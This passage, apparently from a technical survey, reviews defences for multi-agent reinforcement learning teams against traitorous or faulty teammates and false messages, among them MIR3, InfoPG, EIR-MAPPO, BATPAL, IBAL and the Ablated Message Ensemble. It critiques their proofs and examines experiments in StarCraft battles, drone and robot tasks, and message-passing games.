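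The next assumption is uniform coverage, which means that every history is equally likely when averaged over all attacks. Real histories are far from uniform. Even an agent with two actions has about 10^45 possible action sequences over 150 steps, the maximum length of a StarCraft episode in these experiments, and a team that plays sensibly produces very few of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice and that their own tests with one or two adversaries violate it. They defend it as a way to ensure that the analysis overlooks no attack, and point out that MIR3 did well in the tests anyway.

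A related problem, more important in practice, is that the proof combines entropies from two different sets of histories. Mutual information is the overall entropy of actions minus their entropy given the history, with both measured on the same histories. The proof takes the first from play under attack and the second from ordinary play, then treats the difference as the mutual information of ordinary play. This result can differ widely from the true value. MIR3 penalises only reactions that occur in training. For example, a robot might always turn left in training but turn right on receiving a signal that no healthy teammate ever sends. Its mutual information in training is zero, so it incurs no penalty, yet an attacker who sends the signal controls it completely.

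The most serious gap is midway through the derivation, where the expected reward under attack appears in one line and is missing from the next, so the final bound does not include it. Dropping a term from a lower bound is valid only if the term cannot be negative, and the proposition does not require rewards to be non-negative.

Without that requirement, the bound can be false. Suppose two robots each turn left or right once and observe nothing. The reward is 0 if both turn left and −10 otherwise, and both robots have learned to always turn left. They use no information, so the bound implies that J is at least 0. But an attacker who controls either robot can make it turn right, which lowers J to −10. The assumption of uniform coverage holds in this example because there is only one possible history.

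If rewards cannot be negative and the number of actions is finite, the bound is true but uninformative. All four parts of J are then zero or more, so J is at least as large as the reward without an attack. This simpler bound is closer to J than the one in the proof, which also subtracts a penalty. Ordinary training already maximises the simpler bound without using a penalty, so the inequality gives no reason to prefer a team that uses less information. It also does not guarantee that the reward under attack is above zero, or show that lowering mutual information raises that reward. The preprint states that the bound can be loose and relies on its experimental results instead.

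### Marines with a traitor in the ranks

Most of those experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a small army fights one controlled by the computer. Each soldier on the learning side is a separate agent with a limited view. Li and colleagues found that a single adversary made the standard battles unwinnable, so they gave the team extra soldiers. In one of the six tasks, four marines fight three. If one of the four is the adversary, the other three face an equal number of enemies.

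The attack in these tests is adaptive, unlike the one on the masked runner. For each defence, the researchers trained five teams from different random starting points, froze their policies, and then trained a new adversary in place of each team member in turn. The result for four marines therefore averages 20 combinations of team and traitor. As with any trained adversary, the measured damage is only a lower bound on the worst case, although Li and colleagues call these attacks optimal.

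MIR3 scored higher under attack than every baseline in all six tasks, both with MADDPG and with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. MIR3's performance without an attack did not suffer. It also scored highest in battles with two traitors.

In the preprint, the baselines performed well against the adversaries from their own training but failed against the new ones. The Go programs in the previous section failed in the same way, because the adversary found in training was weaker than one trained against the finished defence. MIR3 avoids this particular problem because it has no training adversary to overfit to.

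The comparison may be unfair to M3DDPG, though, because it was designed for continuous actions, which can be changed slightly. A marine either shoots a given enemy or does not, so Li and colleagues changed the action probabilities instead. They also had to keep these changes very small, because larger ones stopped the team from learning to cooperate.

In recordings of the battles with plain MADDPG, the traitor drew the other marines forward without shooting, and the enemy killed them. Marines trained with the MADDPG-based baselines were rarely drawn away, but they spread their shots over several enemies and lost. MIR3 marines were not drawn away and concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, though with nine marines against eight, they too sometimes split their fire. Under QMIX, the traitor still swayed the MIR3 marines in that battle, but less than it swayed the others, and the MIR3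 team won.

Surprisingly, it was the penalised marines that kept concentrating their fire, even though Li and colleagues class this as a tactic that depends on the history. They suggest that exploring actions close to generally useful ones helps a team to preserve such tactics. A simpler explanation may be that the game lists "attack enemy 1" as a single action, so if every marine has a strong habit of choosing it, the team concentrates its fire without any marine watching a teammate. The penalty encourages such habits, particularly under MADDPG and QMIX, whose deterministic policies cannot reduce the penalty by adding noise.

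The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the official one, that penalised agents rely less on their teammates. One test would be to penalise the variety of actions directly, without reference to histories, and see whether the team becomes equally robust. Another would be to change only a teammate's position in a marine's observation and measure how often the marine changes its action.

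MIR3 also outperformed plain MADDPG in all three tests of difficult conditions without an attacker. In two StarCraft tasks, Li and colleagues added random noise to every observation, made agents repeat their previous action 30% of the time, or raised the computer opponent from difficulty level 7 to level 9. The max-min methods improved on plain MADDPG only modestly. They train a team to handle the worst its teammates might do, which is a narrow range of problems that doesn't include sensor noise.

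### How large the penalty should be

The method depends heavily on λ, which Li and colleagues varied from 0 (plain MADDPG) to 1 in the battle of four marines against three. As λ rose to 0.0005, the team became more robust and performed slightly better without an attack, but at higher values both robustness and performance without an attack collapsed.

In the message-and-sensor example, by contrast, a stricter limit on information always helped an agent whose message had never failed in training, because it moved the score under attack from 0% towards 50%. The results differ because a random guess at a coin flip is right half the time, whereas a marine that ignores its surroundings cannot find the enemy and loses with or without a traitor. In a task like StarCraft, a limit on information can help only while the agent still has unimportant information to give up.

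The penalty covers everything in a marine's history, including enemy positions and its own health, without singling out information about teammates. If a teammate's movements are the best guide to where the enemy is, a penalised marine should keep following the teammate and use less of its other information. MIR3 should therefore protect a team best when agents gain little in ordinary play from relying on their teammates.

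The best value also varies between settings. The preprint uses 0.0005 for StarCraft with MADDPG, 0.0001 for StarCraft with QMIX, and 0.00005 for a robot task. The first is at the edge of the collapse, so a designer who used it on a new task could easily overshoot. If other tasks behave like this one, a designer can look for the right value without simulating an attack, because performance collapses at the same point with or without one. Li and colleagues had more information to choose from, since their sweep also measured performance under attack.

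### Drones and small wheeled robots

StarCraft agents choose from a list of actions, so Li and colleagues tested continuous control with simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors). They trained them with MAPPO, an algorithm that learns randomised policies. In two tasks and with one or two adversaries, MIR3 again kept its ordinary performance and was the most robust method. The strongest rival was EIR, which tries to identify unreliable teammates and adjusts to them. It identified them accurately but scored lower than MIR3 under attack.

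The last task is a rendezvous, in which ten robots start at random positions and must gather in one place. In simulation, plain MADDPG robots learned to form a tight group and wait for stragglers, because every robot eventually arrived during training. An adversary can keep such a group waiting indefinitely by staying away, and can first lure the majority away from robots that have not yet joined.

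The MIR3 robots instead chased the adversary when it fled, although they had never met one before. The preprint calls this clear evidence that suppressing mutual information makes agents more adaptive, but a robot that chases an adversary is reacting to it closely. Perhaps the robots learned to move towards the other robots because that works after almost any history, and the penalty discouraged them from also learning to stop once most of the group had arrived. This simpler rule is better when the adversary wants to keep the group apart, but an adversary with a different aim, such as leading the swarm out of the area it should be guarding, could exploit it.

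The researchers then copied the policies onto ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines made for teaching, in an arena two metres square. They ran each method ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward on average than the best baseline. Plain MADDPG failed completely, with several robots malfunctioning and never joining the others. Under the other baselines, the adversary misled at least one robot. The MIR3 robots gathered without following the adversary. The chase seen in simulation did not appear, a difference the preprint attributes to collisions, friction and imprecise sensing.

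The robots had to cope with noise and physics they had not trained for, which made this test harder than simulation. But the adversary's policy also came from the simulator, so it had the same disadvantage, and an adversary trained in the arena might have done more damage. Ten runs per method is also a small sample for judging a difference of 14%, especially when one stray robot can spoil a run.

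### Training cost and the number of threats

Part of the case for MIR3 is that it is cheap. The preprint reports these average times, in seconds per training epoch, for four marines against three and for ten robots in the rendezvous task:

| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Rendezvous, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
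| M3DDPG | 0.41 | not applicable | 2.16 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | not applicable | 2.82 |

M3DDPG and ROMAX need the kind of critic that MADDPG has, so they do not work with QMIX. In the rendezvous task, MIR3 took only 3% longer than undefended training, while the max-min methods took 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as MIR3. But with nine marines against eight, MIR3 took 55% longer than plain MADDPG, and the max-min methods took longer still.

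Speed matters most when there are too many possible threats to train against one by one. According to the preprint, MIR3 may be less effective than max-min training against the worst adversary if a task has only one or very few threat scenarios.

Most of the StarCraft tests are close to that situation. An attacker could take over a team of four marines in 15 ways, but the main tests use a single traitor, which leaves four. If the preprint is right, a max-min method that concentrated on those four cases should have been hard to beat. MIR3 won anyway, perhaps because it is better than its designers' caveat implies, or because the max-min baselines were weak. According to the preprint, ROM-Q did not reach a stable balance between attackers and defenders in training, which points to weak baselines. A harder test for MIR3 would be a comparison with a team trained against each of the four possible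 traitors until newly trained adversaries stopped doing better against it.

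## Teams that learn more about their teammates instead

MIR3 teams never meet an unreliable teammate in training, so they get no practice in recognising one. Several other methods instead have agents use more information about their teammates to judge which ones to rely on. A robot that has seen a teammate go the wrong way three times can then stop following it, rather than reacting less to every teammate, faulty or not.

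### Agents that exchange their intended actions

Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, make each agent's policy depend directly on what its neighbours intend to do. Their method, InfoPG, works as follows at each step:

1. Each agent picks a provisional action from its own observation.
2. It sends a numerical description of that choice to the agents near it.
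3. It revises its choice in the light of its neighbours' provisional actions. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, up to three in the experiments.
4. Each agent takes its final action and receives its own reward.
5. If the action worked well, training makes the agent more likely to choose it again when its neighbours intend the same things.

Konan and colleagues argue that this training raises the mutual information between two agents' actions, because it raises a lower bound:

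π log π ≤ I(action of agent i; action of agent j)

Here π is the probability of agent i's most likely action, given what agent j does. The bound is trivially true, because its left side is never above zero and mutual information is never below zero, so it holds even for two agents that ignore each other. The argument also depends on each agent taking all its actions equally often overall. An agent can then become surer of its action only by following its neighbour more closely. With two actions, raising π from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the mutual information from 0.03 to 0.53 bits.

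Following a faulty neighbour more closely is a mistake, so the method has two versions. Plain InfoPG learns only from outcomes better than expected. Advantage InfoPG also learns from outcomes worse than expected, which make the agent less likely to respond to its neighbour in that way again. It can therefore reduce the agent's dependence on its neighbour as well as increase it.

To compare the two, Konan and colleagues used Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons rises and falls to roll a ball along. They made the middle piston move at random throughout training. They also tested MOA, an earlier method that rewards mutual information between agents. These are the average results over 100 trials when every piston worked:

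| Method | Team reward | Steps needed (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoPG | 7.47 | 17 |
| Advantage InfoPG | 7.33 | 28 |
| MOA | 4.10 | 92 |

In Konan and colleagues' training curves for the test with the random piston, Advantage InfoPG held up best. InfoPG and MOA both learned much less well than before, though InfoPG still did better than MOA. Plain InfoPG is slightly better than Advantage InfoPG when all teammates are reliable, but it loses that lead when one of them acts randomly.

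The random piston is an easy opponent, though. It has no aim, it stays in the same place, and its neighbours train beside it from the start, so they can learn to always ignore it. It resembles a message that is often wrong in training, which even an agent without a defence learns to distrust. The experiment does not include an adaptive attack or a teammate that works properly in training and fails later.

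### Why raising and lowering mutual information can both help

MIR3 penalises the information that an agent's action carries about its whole history, whereas InfoPG concerns the information that one agent's action carries about another's. The actions of a robot that follows only its private sensor may carry many bits about its history but none about its teammates' actions. If two robots obey the same traffic light, each one's action carries a full bit about the other's, even if they never observe each other.

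If each agent chooses its action independently given its own history, the mutual information between two agents' actions cannot exceed the mutual information between either agent's action and its history. A very large MIR3 penalty would therefore eliminate all coordination of the kind that InfoPG encourages.

The methods also differ in what agents experience. A MIR3 team's reward doesn't indicate which teammates to distrust, so the best the team can do is make agents depend less on all their teammates. Agents trained with Advantage InfoPG get that feedback from their experience with the faulty piston. Plain InfoPG and MOA both encourage agents to depend on each other, and both did badly with an unreliable teammate, which is consistent with the case for MIR3.

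### Updating a belief about a teammate

An agent that meets a bad teammate only after training needs some way to recognise it during play. Game theory offers a model for this, the Bayesian game, in which each player has a hidden type and the others hold probabilities, called beliefs, about what it is. In a team, a teammate's type might be healthy or hostile. An agent starts with a prior belief and revises it with Bayes' rule:

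P(hostile | evidence) = P(evidence | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(evidence)

In the message-and-sensor example, where the sensor is right 90% of the time, a healthy peer always sends the truth and a hostile one inverts every message. Suppose the agent plays many rounds without learning the correct answers, and begins with a 10% belief that its peer is hostile. In the first round, the message and the sensor disagree. This happens 10% of the time with a healthy peer and 90% of the time with a hostile one, so the new belief is

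(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

A second disagreement would raise it to 90%, and an agreement would return it to 10%.

The agent's policy then depends on how likely it thinks the peer is to be hostile. When the message and the sensor disagree, it should follow the message if that probability is below 50% and the sensor if it is above. Once it is almost certain that the peer is hostile, it can score nearly 100% by guessing the opposite of every message, compared with 90% if the message were masked. A cleverer attacker would send random messages, which are useless to the agent and bring it back to 90%.

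### Beliefs about which marine is the traitor

Simin Li, who also led the work on MIR3, built this idea into a learning algorithm with Guo and other colleagues in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023). They assume that at most one agent per episode is hostile and that it stays hostile until the episode ends. They contrast an "ex ante" team, which chooses one policy that does well on average over all possible traitors, with an "ex interim" team, which acts on its current belief about who the traitor is and so can keep cooperating with the others.

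To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an agent needs a model of how every teammate would behave, which it does not have after training. The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, therefore trains a network to estimate each agent's belief from its history, using the true types as labels. The policy receives the history and the belief. The team and the adversary train together, but the adversary learns faster so that the team always faces a nearly up-to-date attack.

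A belief adds no information to the history, so a large enough network could in principle do without one. The benefit comes from the labels used in training, from which the network learns what information to extract from the history.

In their main test, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of adaptive attack as in the MIR3 experiments on a simple two-player game, a food-gathering task with four agents, and the StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In all three, EIR-MAPPO outperformed the other defences under attack, did about as well as a team that was told who the traitor was, and lost no performance in ordinary play. Li and colleagues also tried random teammates, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all these conditions, EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81% more than the baselines in the simple game, 5.88% more in food gathering and 25.45% more in StarCraft.

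One recording shows how beliefs can affect when marines retreat. When the traitor advanced towards a team without beliefs, two damaged marines retreated, as they should when a healthy marine comes forward to cover them. The traitor gave no cover, and the enemy killed another weak marine they had left exposed. EIR-MAPPO marines, which do have beliefs, retreated only when one of their own healthy teammates took the front position.

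### When the adversary's aim is unknown

EIR-MAPPO learns to recognise adversaries that do as much damage as possible. But a faulty robot may do only moderate damage, and an attacker may have some other goal, such as keeping one agent out of an area. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the hidden type to include the adversary's aim.

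There are endlessly many possible aims, so they sort adversaries by the damage each would do to a fixed reference team:

severity = (normal payoff − payoff under this attack) / (normal payoff − payoff under the worst attack)

If the reference team normally scores 100 and the worst attack reduces that to 20, an attack that leaves it with 70 has a severity of 30/80, or about 0.38. Kazari and Dán divide the scale into four equal bands, which puts this attack in the second. Their method, BATPAL, trains one adversary for each band. Each adversary does as much damage as it can to the current team, but its severity against the reference team must stay within its band. The team learns to estimate which teammate is hostile and how severe the attack is.

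They prove that the bands limit how much a team loses by not having prepared for the actual attack. Suppose the team sees the full state of the game and knows which band it faces. If it prepares for the worst attack in band k of K, this loss is at most k/K of the difference between the normal and the worst payoff. For the mildest of four bands, the limit is a quarter of that difference. The proof does not cover the losses of a team that has to infer the band and gets it wrong.

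The tests pitted every team against the same ten adversaries. These are some of the win rates in a StarCraft battle of five against five:

| Adversary | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | RAP | No defence | Adversary's type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| From BATPAL's training, highest severity | 70% | 7% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
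| Minimises reward, new to every team | 72% | 35% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Rewarded for damage and for looking normal | 71% | 56% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

RAP is an earlier defence that trains against a population of adversaries. The last column gives results for a team trained against that particular adversary and told it was present.

EIR-MAPPO does much worse here than in its own paper, where it came close to the highest possible reward. One reason may be that the loyal agents are outnumbered in a battle of five against five, whereas a team of four marines with one traitor still has three loyal marines against three enemies. Training against a broader range of adversaries also seems to help, since BATPAL did better than EIR-MAPPO even against the adversary trained to beat EIR-MAPPO.

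The test used the same ten adversaries against every team, so it is less demanding than an adaptive attack on each finished team. BATPAL may have had an advantage against the first adversary in the table because the two trained together. A new adversary trained against the frozen BATPAL team might win more often, as happened repeatedly in Go.

Kazari and Dán also tested BATPAL without the belief, and its win rate against the adversary that minimises reward fell from 72% to 33%. Replacing the belief with the adversary's true type gave a win rate of only 34%. They explain that the type records how severe an attack is, not how it works, so even a correct label can mislead a team about an attack it has never encountered. Training with uncertain beliefs probably also gives a team more practice at acting on mixed evidence.

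### Practising without one's teammates

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use mutual information to design the attack instead of the defence. Their method, IBAL, splits a team at random into two groups at the start of each training episode. It then measures how much the second group influences the first:

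I(o₁, a₁; a₂ | history) = I(o₁; a₂ | a₁, history) + I(a₁; a₂ | history)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' actions, and o₁ is what the first group observes next. The first term on the right measures how far the second group's actions show up in what the first group sees, and the second term how closely the two groups' actions go together. IBAL attacks each term separately:

- It finds the parts of an agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions and sets them to zero. In StarCraft, these turn out to be the numbers that describe the teammates in the other group. In practice, IBAL blinds both groups to each other.
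- At some steps, it replaces the first group's actions with the ones that reveal least about what the second group is doing. In the battles Lee and colleagues examined, this usually meant retreating. The replacements become more frequent once the team wins at least 80% of its games.

The team trains under these attacks with an ordinary algorithm, usually QMIX. Unlike the masked runner, an IBAL agent trains with part of its view missing and gets its full view back afterwards. It can still use information about its teammates, but it has also learned to act without it.

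To save computation, IBAL scores each part of the observation and each teammate separately. Lee and colleagues justify this with an upper bound whose proof wrongly assumes that learning an extra fact can never raise the mutual information between two others. Suppose a door opens when exactly one of two teammates presses a button, and each presses half the time at random. An observer who sees only the door learns nothing about what the first teammate did, but one who also knows what the second did can work it out. IBAL may miss such combinations. The error affects how strong the attack is in training but does not invalidate the measured win rates.

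The main rival, WALL, trains against an attack that takes over one agent's actions and then those of the agents that react to it most. Lee and colleagues average each team's win rate over six conditions, and IBAL leads WALL by 10 to 17 points in the three smallest battles. But two of the six conditions are IBAL's own attack and WALL's. The last column below leaves these out and averages the other four: no attack, random disturbances, small harmful changes to observations, and a varied set of attackers that force bad actions.

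| Battle | Under IBAL's attack: QMIX / WALL / IBAL | Other four conditions: WALL / IBAL |
|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three | 0% / 0% / 78% | 76% / 84% |
| Three stalkers against three zealots | 6% / 26% / 92% | 94% / 95% |
| Five mixed units against five | 3% / 14% / 79% | 91% / 93% |

Most of IBAL's lead therefore comes from the attack it trained on. Lee and colleagues generated the test attacks with new random seeds, but they were the same kind of attack, and none came from a new adversary trained against the finished IBAL team. IBAL's results with missing teammates are more convincing, because agents did not disappear in training. With one of eight marines disabled, IBAL won 88% of battles against eight enemies. When Lee and colleagues trained it with random noise in place of zeros, it won 78%.

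### How these methods compare with MIR3

The only direct comparison appears to come from MIR3's own designers. The strongest rival in their drone experiments was EIR, the belief-based method of Li and colleagues. EIR identified the unreliable drones but still scored lower than MIR3 under an adaptive attack. An agent can know who the traitor is without knowing how to respond. EIR's designers also assumed a single traitor, so the method was not built for the drone tests with two.

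Independent researchers have not yet answered the question. Lee and colleagues cite MIR3 but do not include it among the QMIX teams they test, and Kazari and Dán leave it out of their main comparison. Both IBAL and MIR3 outperformed ERNIE in StarCraft, but in different battles and under different attacks, so we can't use those results to rank them. It would be useful to freeze a MIR3 team, a BATPAL team and an IBAL team, then train a new adversary against each in the same battle.

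### When inference fails

An adversary can exploit an agent's belief about it by behaving well until it matters. In the message-and-sensor example, suppose a hostile peer tells the truth for three rounds, and the sensor agrees with its message each time. Each agreement divides the odds that the peer is hostile by nine, so the agent's estimate of that probability falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 6,600. In the fourth round, which decides the game, the peer lies. The sensor disagrees, but the estimate rises only to 0.14%, so the agent follows the lie.

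The agent's model wrongly assumes that hostile peers always lie. If the agent instead expects a hostile peer to be honest for the first three rounds, it learns nothing from the peer's agreement in those rounds, and its belief that the peer is hostile stays at 10%. The disagreement in the fourth round then raises that belief to 50%, as it would have in the first round. A good model stops the adversary from earning false trust, but the honest rounds still don't help the agent tell whether the peer is hostile.

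Kazari and Dán's last adversary comes closest to this case, because its reward favours looking normal. It did less damage to the undefended team than the adversary that simply minimised reward, which suggests that looking normal limits the damage an adversary can do in this battle. It would limit the damage much less in a task where a single action decides the outcome.

Learning about teammates may also take too long. Li and colleagues prove that their ex interim team does at least as well as an ex ante team, but only as time goes to infinity, when the beliefs have settled on the truth. The beliefs settle faster the more a hostile teammate's behaviour differs from an honest one's. If the peer inverts every message, each round supplies 2.5 bits of evidence on average. If it inverts only 20% of them, the message and sensor disagree 26% of the time instead of 10%, and each round supplies 0.15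 bits. Raising the agent's belief that the peer is hostile from 10% to 50% takes 3.2 bits, so the agent needs about 21 rounds, by which time the peer will have inverted about four messages and a StarCraft team may already have lost its battle.

Kazari and Dán prove that two adversaries who do different amounts of damage must also behave differently, which ought to help a team tell them apart. But the guaranteed difference can be tiny. If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, two attacks that differ by 0.1 in average reward may differ in behaviour by as little as 0.007 bits per step.

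The team's belief must also give every possible threat some probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL both assume at most one traitor, and an attacker who controls two agents could exploit this by having one of them misbehave openly. As the team becomes certain that this agent is the traitor, its belief that any other agent is hostile falls towards zero, and the second traitor can misbehave with little suspicion. To prevent this, the team would have to consider every combination of traitors. For ten agents and four levels of severity, that raises the number of cases from 41 to almost 10 million.

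## Agents that read only a few messages at a time

An agent that relies on messages does not always have to consider every possible combination of traitors. If most of its peers report on the same thing and only a few peers are liars, it does not have to work out which ones are lying.

Suppose ten peers report the distance to a target 50 metres away, and two of them lie and say it is 1,000 metres. The average report is 240 metres, but the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is still 50 metres. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to a trained agent's decisions. With its method, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), an agent makes many separate decisions, each from a few messages, then combines them by a vote or a median.

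### How the agent combines its messages

At every step, each of N agents receives one message from each of the other N − 1. An attacker may replace up to C of the messages to an agent with anything it likes, as long as C is less than half of them. The agent does not know which messages are false. AME works as follows:

1. In training, where all messages are honest, the agent acts on its own observations and k messages drawn at random. This produces a base policy.
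2. In use, the agent lists every possible sample of k messages. With ten messages and k = 2, there are 45 samples.
3. It runs the base policy once for each sample, which gives 45 suggested actions.
4. It takes the action with the most votes. If actions are continuous, such as speeds, it takes the median of each component.

Training takes no more computation than usual, but each decision takes 45 runs of the network instead of one. If there are too many samples, the agent can use a random selection.

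The agent still reads every message, but AME limits how much any one message can affect the final action, because with k = 2 each message appears in only nine of the 45 samples.

### Why most samples must be clean

Call a sample clean if it contains no false message. When two of ten messages are false, the first message drawn is honest with probability 8/10, the next with probability 7/9 and the third with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives the share of clean samples:

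| Messages per sample (k) | Samples | Clean samples | Share clean | Votes that guarantee a clean supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 3 |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 62% | 18 |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 47% | 65 |

With k = 2, the median cannot lie above every clean suggestion, because 28 of the 45 suggestions would then be below it, and no more than half of them can be. For the same reason it cannot lie below them all. With k = 3, the clean samples are a minority and the argument fails, so k can be at most 2. Sun and colleagues state the condition as

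(N−1−C choose k) > ½ × (N−1 choose k)

In this example N is 11, because the agent itself counts, and C is 2. The condition holds for k = 2, since 28 > 22.5, but fails for k = 3, since 56 < 60. If fewer than half the messages are false, k = 1 always satisfies the condition. When the number of messages is very large, the attacker's share must stay below 50% for k = 1, about 29% for k = 2 and about 21% for k = 3.

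A vote needs a different condition, which the agent can check at every step by counting. With k = 2, false messages appear in 17 samples, so any action with at least 18 votes has the support of at least one clean sample. If the clean samples disagree too much, there may be no action with 18 votes. With k = 3, an attacker who controls the 64 contaminated votes can always keep every action below 65 votes, so the limit of k = 2 matters for votes as well.

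When its conditions hold, this proof covers every attack that alters at most C messages per step, including new attacks designed against AME. The experiments on masking and information penalties don't provide such a guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Sun and colleagues prove that the base policy would have chosen each of the agent's actions from some sample of honest messages, but those actions can still be poor. For example, a robot facing an obstacle might have 14 clean samples that favour going left and 14 that favour going right. An attacker who controls another 17 votes can make left win at one step and right at the next, so that the robot never gets past the obstacle. The winning action still gets 31 votes every time, well above the 18 required.

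The guarantee about reward has the same weakness. With voting, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest total that the base policy could earn from randomly drawn honest messages. Sun and colleagues conclude that false messages cannot lower the agent's reward, but the guarantee only rules out a total below that of the worst possible series of draws. With honest messages, the robot could alternate between left and right for 100 steps by chance, but the probability is about 1 in 10^30. They suggest estimating the lowest total from training runs, which would almost never include such a series.

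With continuous actions, the median lies between the lowest and highest clean suggestions, but an action in that range isn't always safe. If honest messages lead to suggested speeds of 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. But if half the clean samples suggest that the robot steer left around the obstacle and half suggest right, the attacker's 17 suggestions can put the median straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

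The bound on reward for continuous actions is

reward under attack ≥ base policy's normal reward − (ε_R + γ·V_max·ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, and ε_P is the largest difference between their distributions of next states, on a scale from 0 to 2. V_max is the largest absolute total reward that any policy can have, and γ is the discount factor. The bound is useful only if the actions in the range lead to nearly the same distribution of next states. In a deterministic world, two slightly different accelerations lead to two different positions, so ε_P is 2 however close those positions are. The bound is then below the lowest possible total reward for any γ above one half.

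### Food, stock and handwritten digits

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Sun and colleagues tested AME in two main games:

- In FoodCollector, nine agents each search for food of their own colour and lose reward at every step until they find it. An agent that sees another agent's food sends it the location.
- In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers, who each pick a distributor at random. The distributors tell one another what their own buyers requested.

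One, two or three attackers altered the messages sent to a chosen victim. Some attacks were simple, such as random messages in the food game or reversed demand figures in the stock game. In the adaptive attack, the attacker used reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward.

AME used k = 2, the largest value that satisfies the median's condition against two attackers in both games. With one or two attackers, its reward stayed close to what it was without an attack. With three attackers, only 10 of 28 samples in the food game are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds, but AME still did better than the alternatives. The rewards of undefended agents fell sharply, sometimes below those of agents that never communicated. Adversarial training, which alternated between training the attacker and the agent, did not help. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to adapt when several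 messages change drastically and any sender could be an attacker.

Another test of AME had nine agents identify a handwritten digit together, with each agent seeing only a small patch of it. The agents had learned what to send one another, and AME again withstood the adaptive attack much better than undefended agents did. Its accuracy also stayed high when six of the eight incoming messages were random, although the guarantee covered only two.

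In one version of AME, the agent takes no vote and instead acts on just two messages drawn at each step. When two adversaries attacked in the food game, this agent earned less than the full ensemble but much more than an undefended agent. Both messages are honest in 54% of draws, whereas an agent that reads all eight messages always reads the false ones too. Much of AME's benefit may therefore come from reading fewer messages, with the vote adding further protection.

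Without an attack, agents earned less when they read fewer messages (a smaller k), because each decision drew on less information. The reduction should be small in the stock game, where each distributor hears from about 30 buyers and all the messages estimate the same demand. A distributor that reads two messages uses information from about 90 buyers, including its own, instead of 300, so its random error is about 1.8 times as large. Combining many such samples recovers some of the lost accuracy.

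### When one peer alone knows

Food is a harder case because only one peer may have seen it. With ten messages and k = 2, that peer's message appears in nine of the 45 samples, and the other 36 lead to whatever action an uninformed agent would take. If two peers know the location, their messages appear in 17 samples, the same number that two liars can contaminate. AME therefore cannot distinguish two liars from two honest peers who know something the others don't. The informed samples outnumber the rest only if at least three peers know the location, although a minority of informed samples can still win a vote if the uninformed samples disagree.

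In an independent test, AME gave some protection against attacks but performed badly even when no one attacked. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, compared it with three other methods in teams of five agents. One game was a version of FoodCollector. In another, Treasure Hunt, each agent knows the location of its own treasure but cannot collect it, so it has to tell the others where to go. Yu and colleagues attribute AME's poor performance to its search for consensus, which keeps an agent from using information that only one peer has.

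These teams are also too small for AME to offer much protection. An agent in a team of five receives four messages, and if one is false, the median's condition allows only k = 1. Yu and colleagues altered each message with a probability of up to 30%. At that highest rate, if the alterations are independent, two or more of the four messages are false in 35% of steps, and the guarantee doesn't cover those steps. This limited protection does not explain the poor results without an attack.

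Yu and colleagues propose judging messages by their content instead. Their method, ADMAC, first rates each possible action using only the agent's own observations and memory. It then adds the ratings that each message suggests, weighted from 0 to 1 by how reliable the message seems. An agent that has already searched a spot and found nothing can give little weight to a message that the target is there.

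ADMAC had the best overall results in all three games, but its filter classified messages less accurately in Treasure Hunt, where agents have little information of their own to check a message against. Its precision and recall were 76% and 79% there, compared with 86% and 90% in the food game. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that messages with unique information are hard to judge. An attacker could exploit this by naming only places the agent has not searched.

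The attacks in this comparison were also weaker than a fully adaptive attack. They either added noise or chose each false message to spoil the next action, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their attacker to reduce reward over a whole game. Attackers can also do more damage by choosing which message to alter, which agent to mislead and when. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) develops attacks that use knowledge of the target system to make these choices.

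Sun and colleagues suggest a filter in which the agent works out what action it would take after reading each message alone, then removes the messages whose actions are furthest from the median. In a test with two hijacked agents and six honest ones, the hijacked agents stood out clearly. Removing false messages would let AME read larger samples. With 29 messages, three of them false, the sample size k can be at most 5, but removing one false message raises that limit to 8. However, an honest peer with unique information may also stand out, and the filter would then remove its message.

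### Compressing what peers send

Other methods limit what each peer puts into a message instead of how many messages an agent reads. Many use an information bottleneck, which trains the sender to keep only the information that helps with the task. For each number in the message, the sender's network produces a mean and a spread, then draws the number from a normal distribution with those values. Training penalises the KL divergence between this distribution and a fixed standard one. If the two match, the penalty is zero, but the number carries no information about what the sender has seen.

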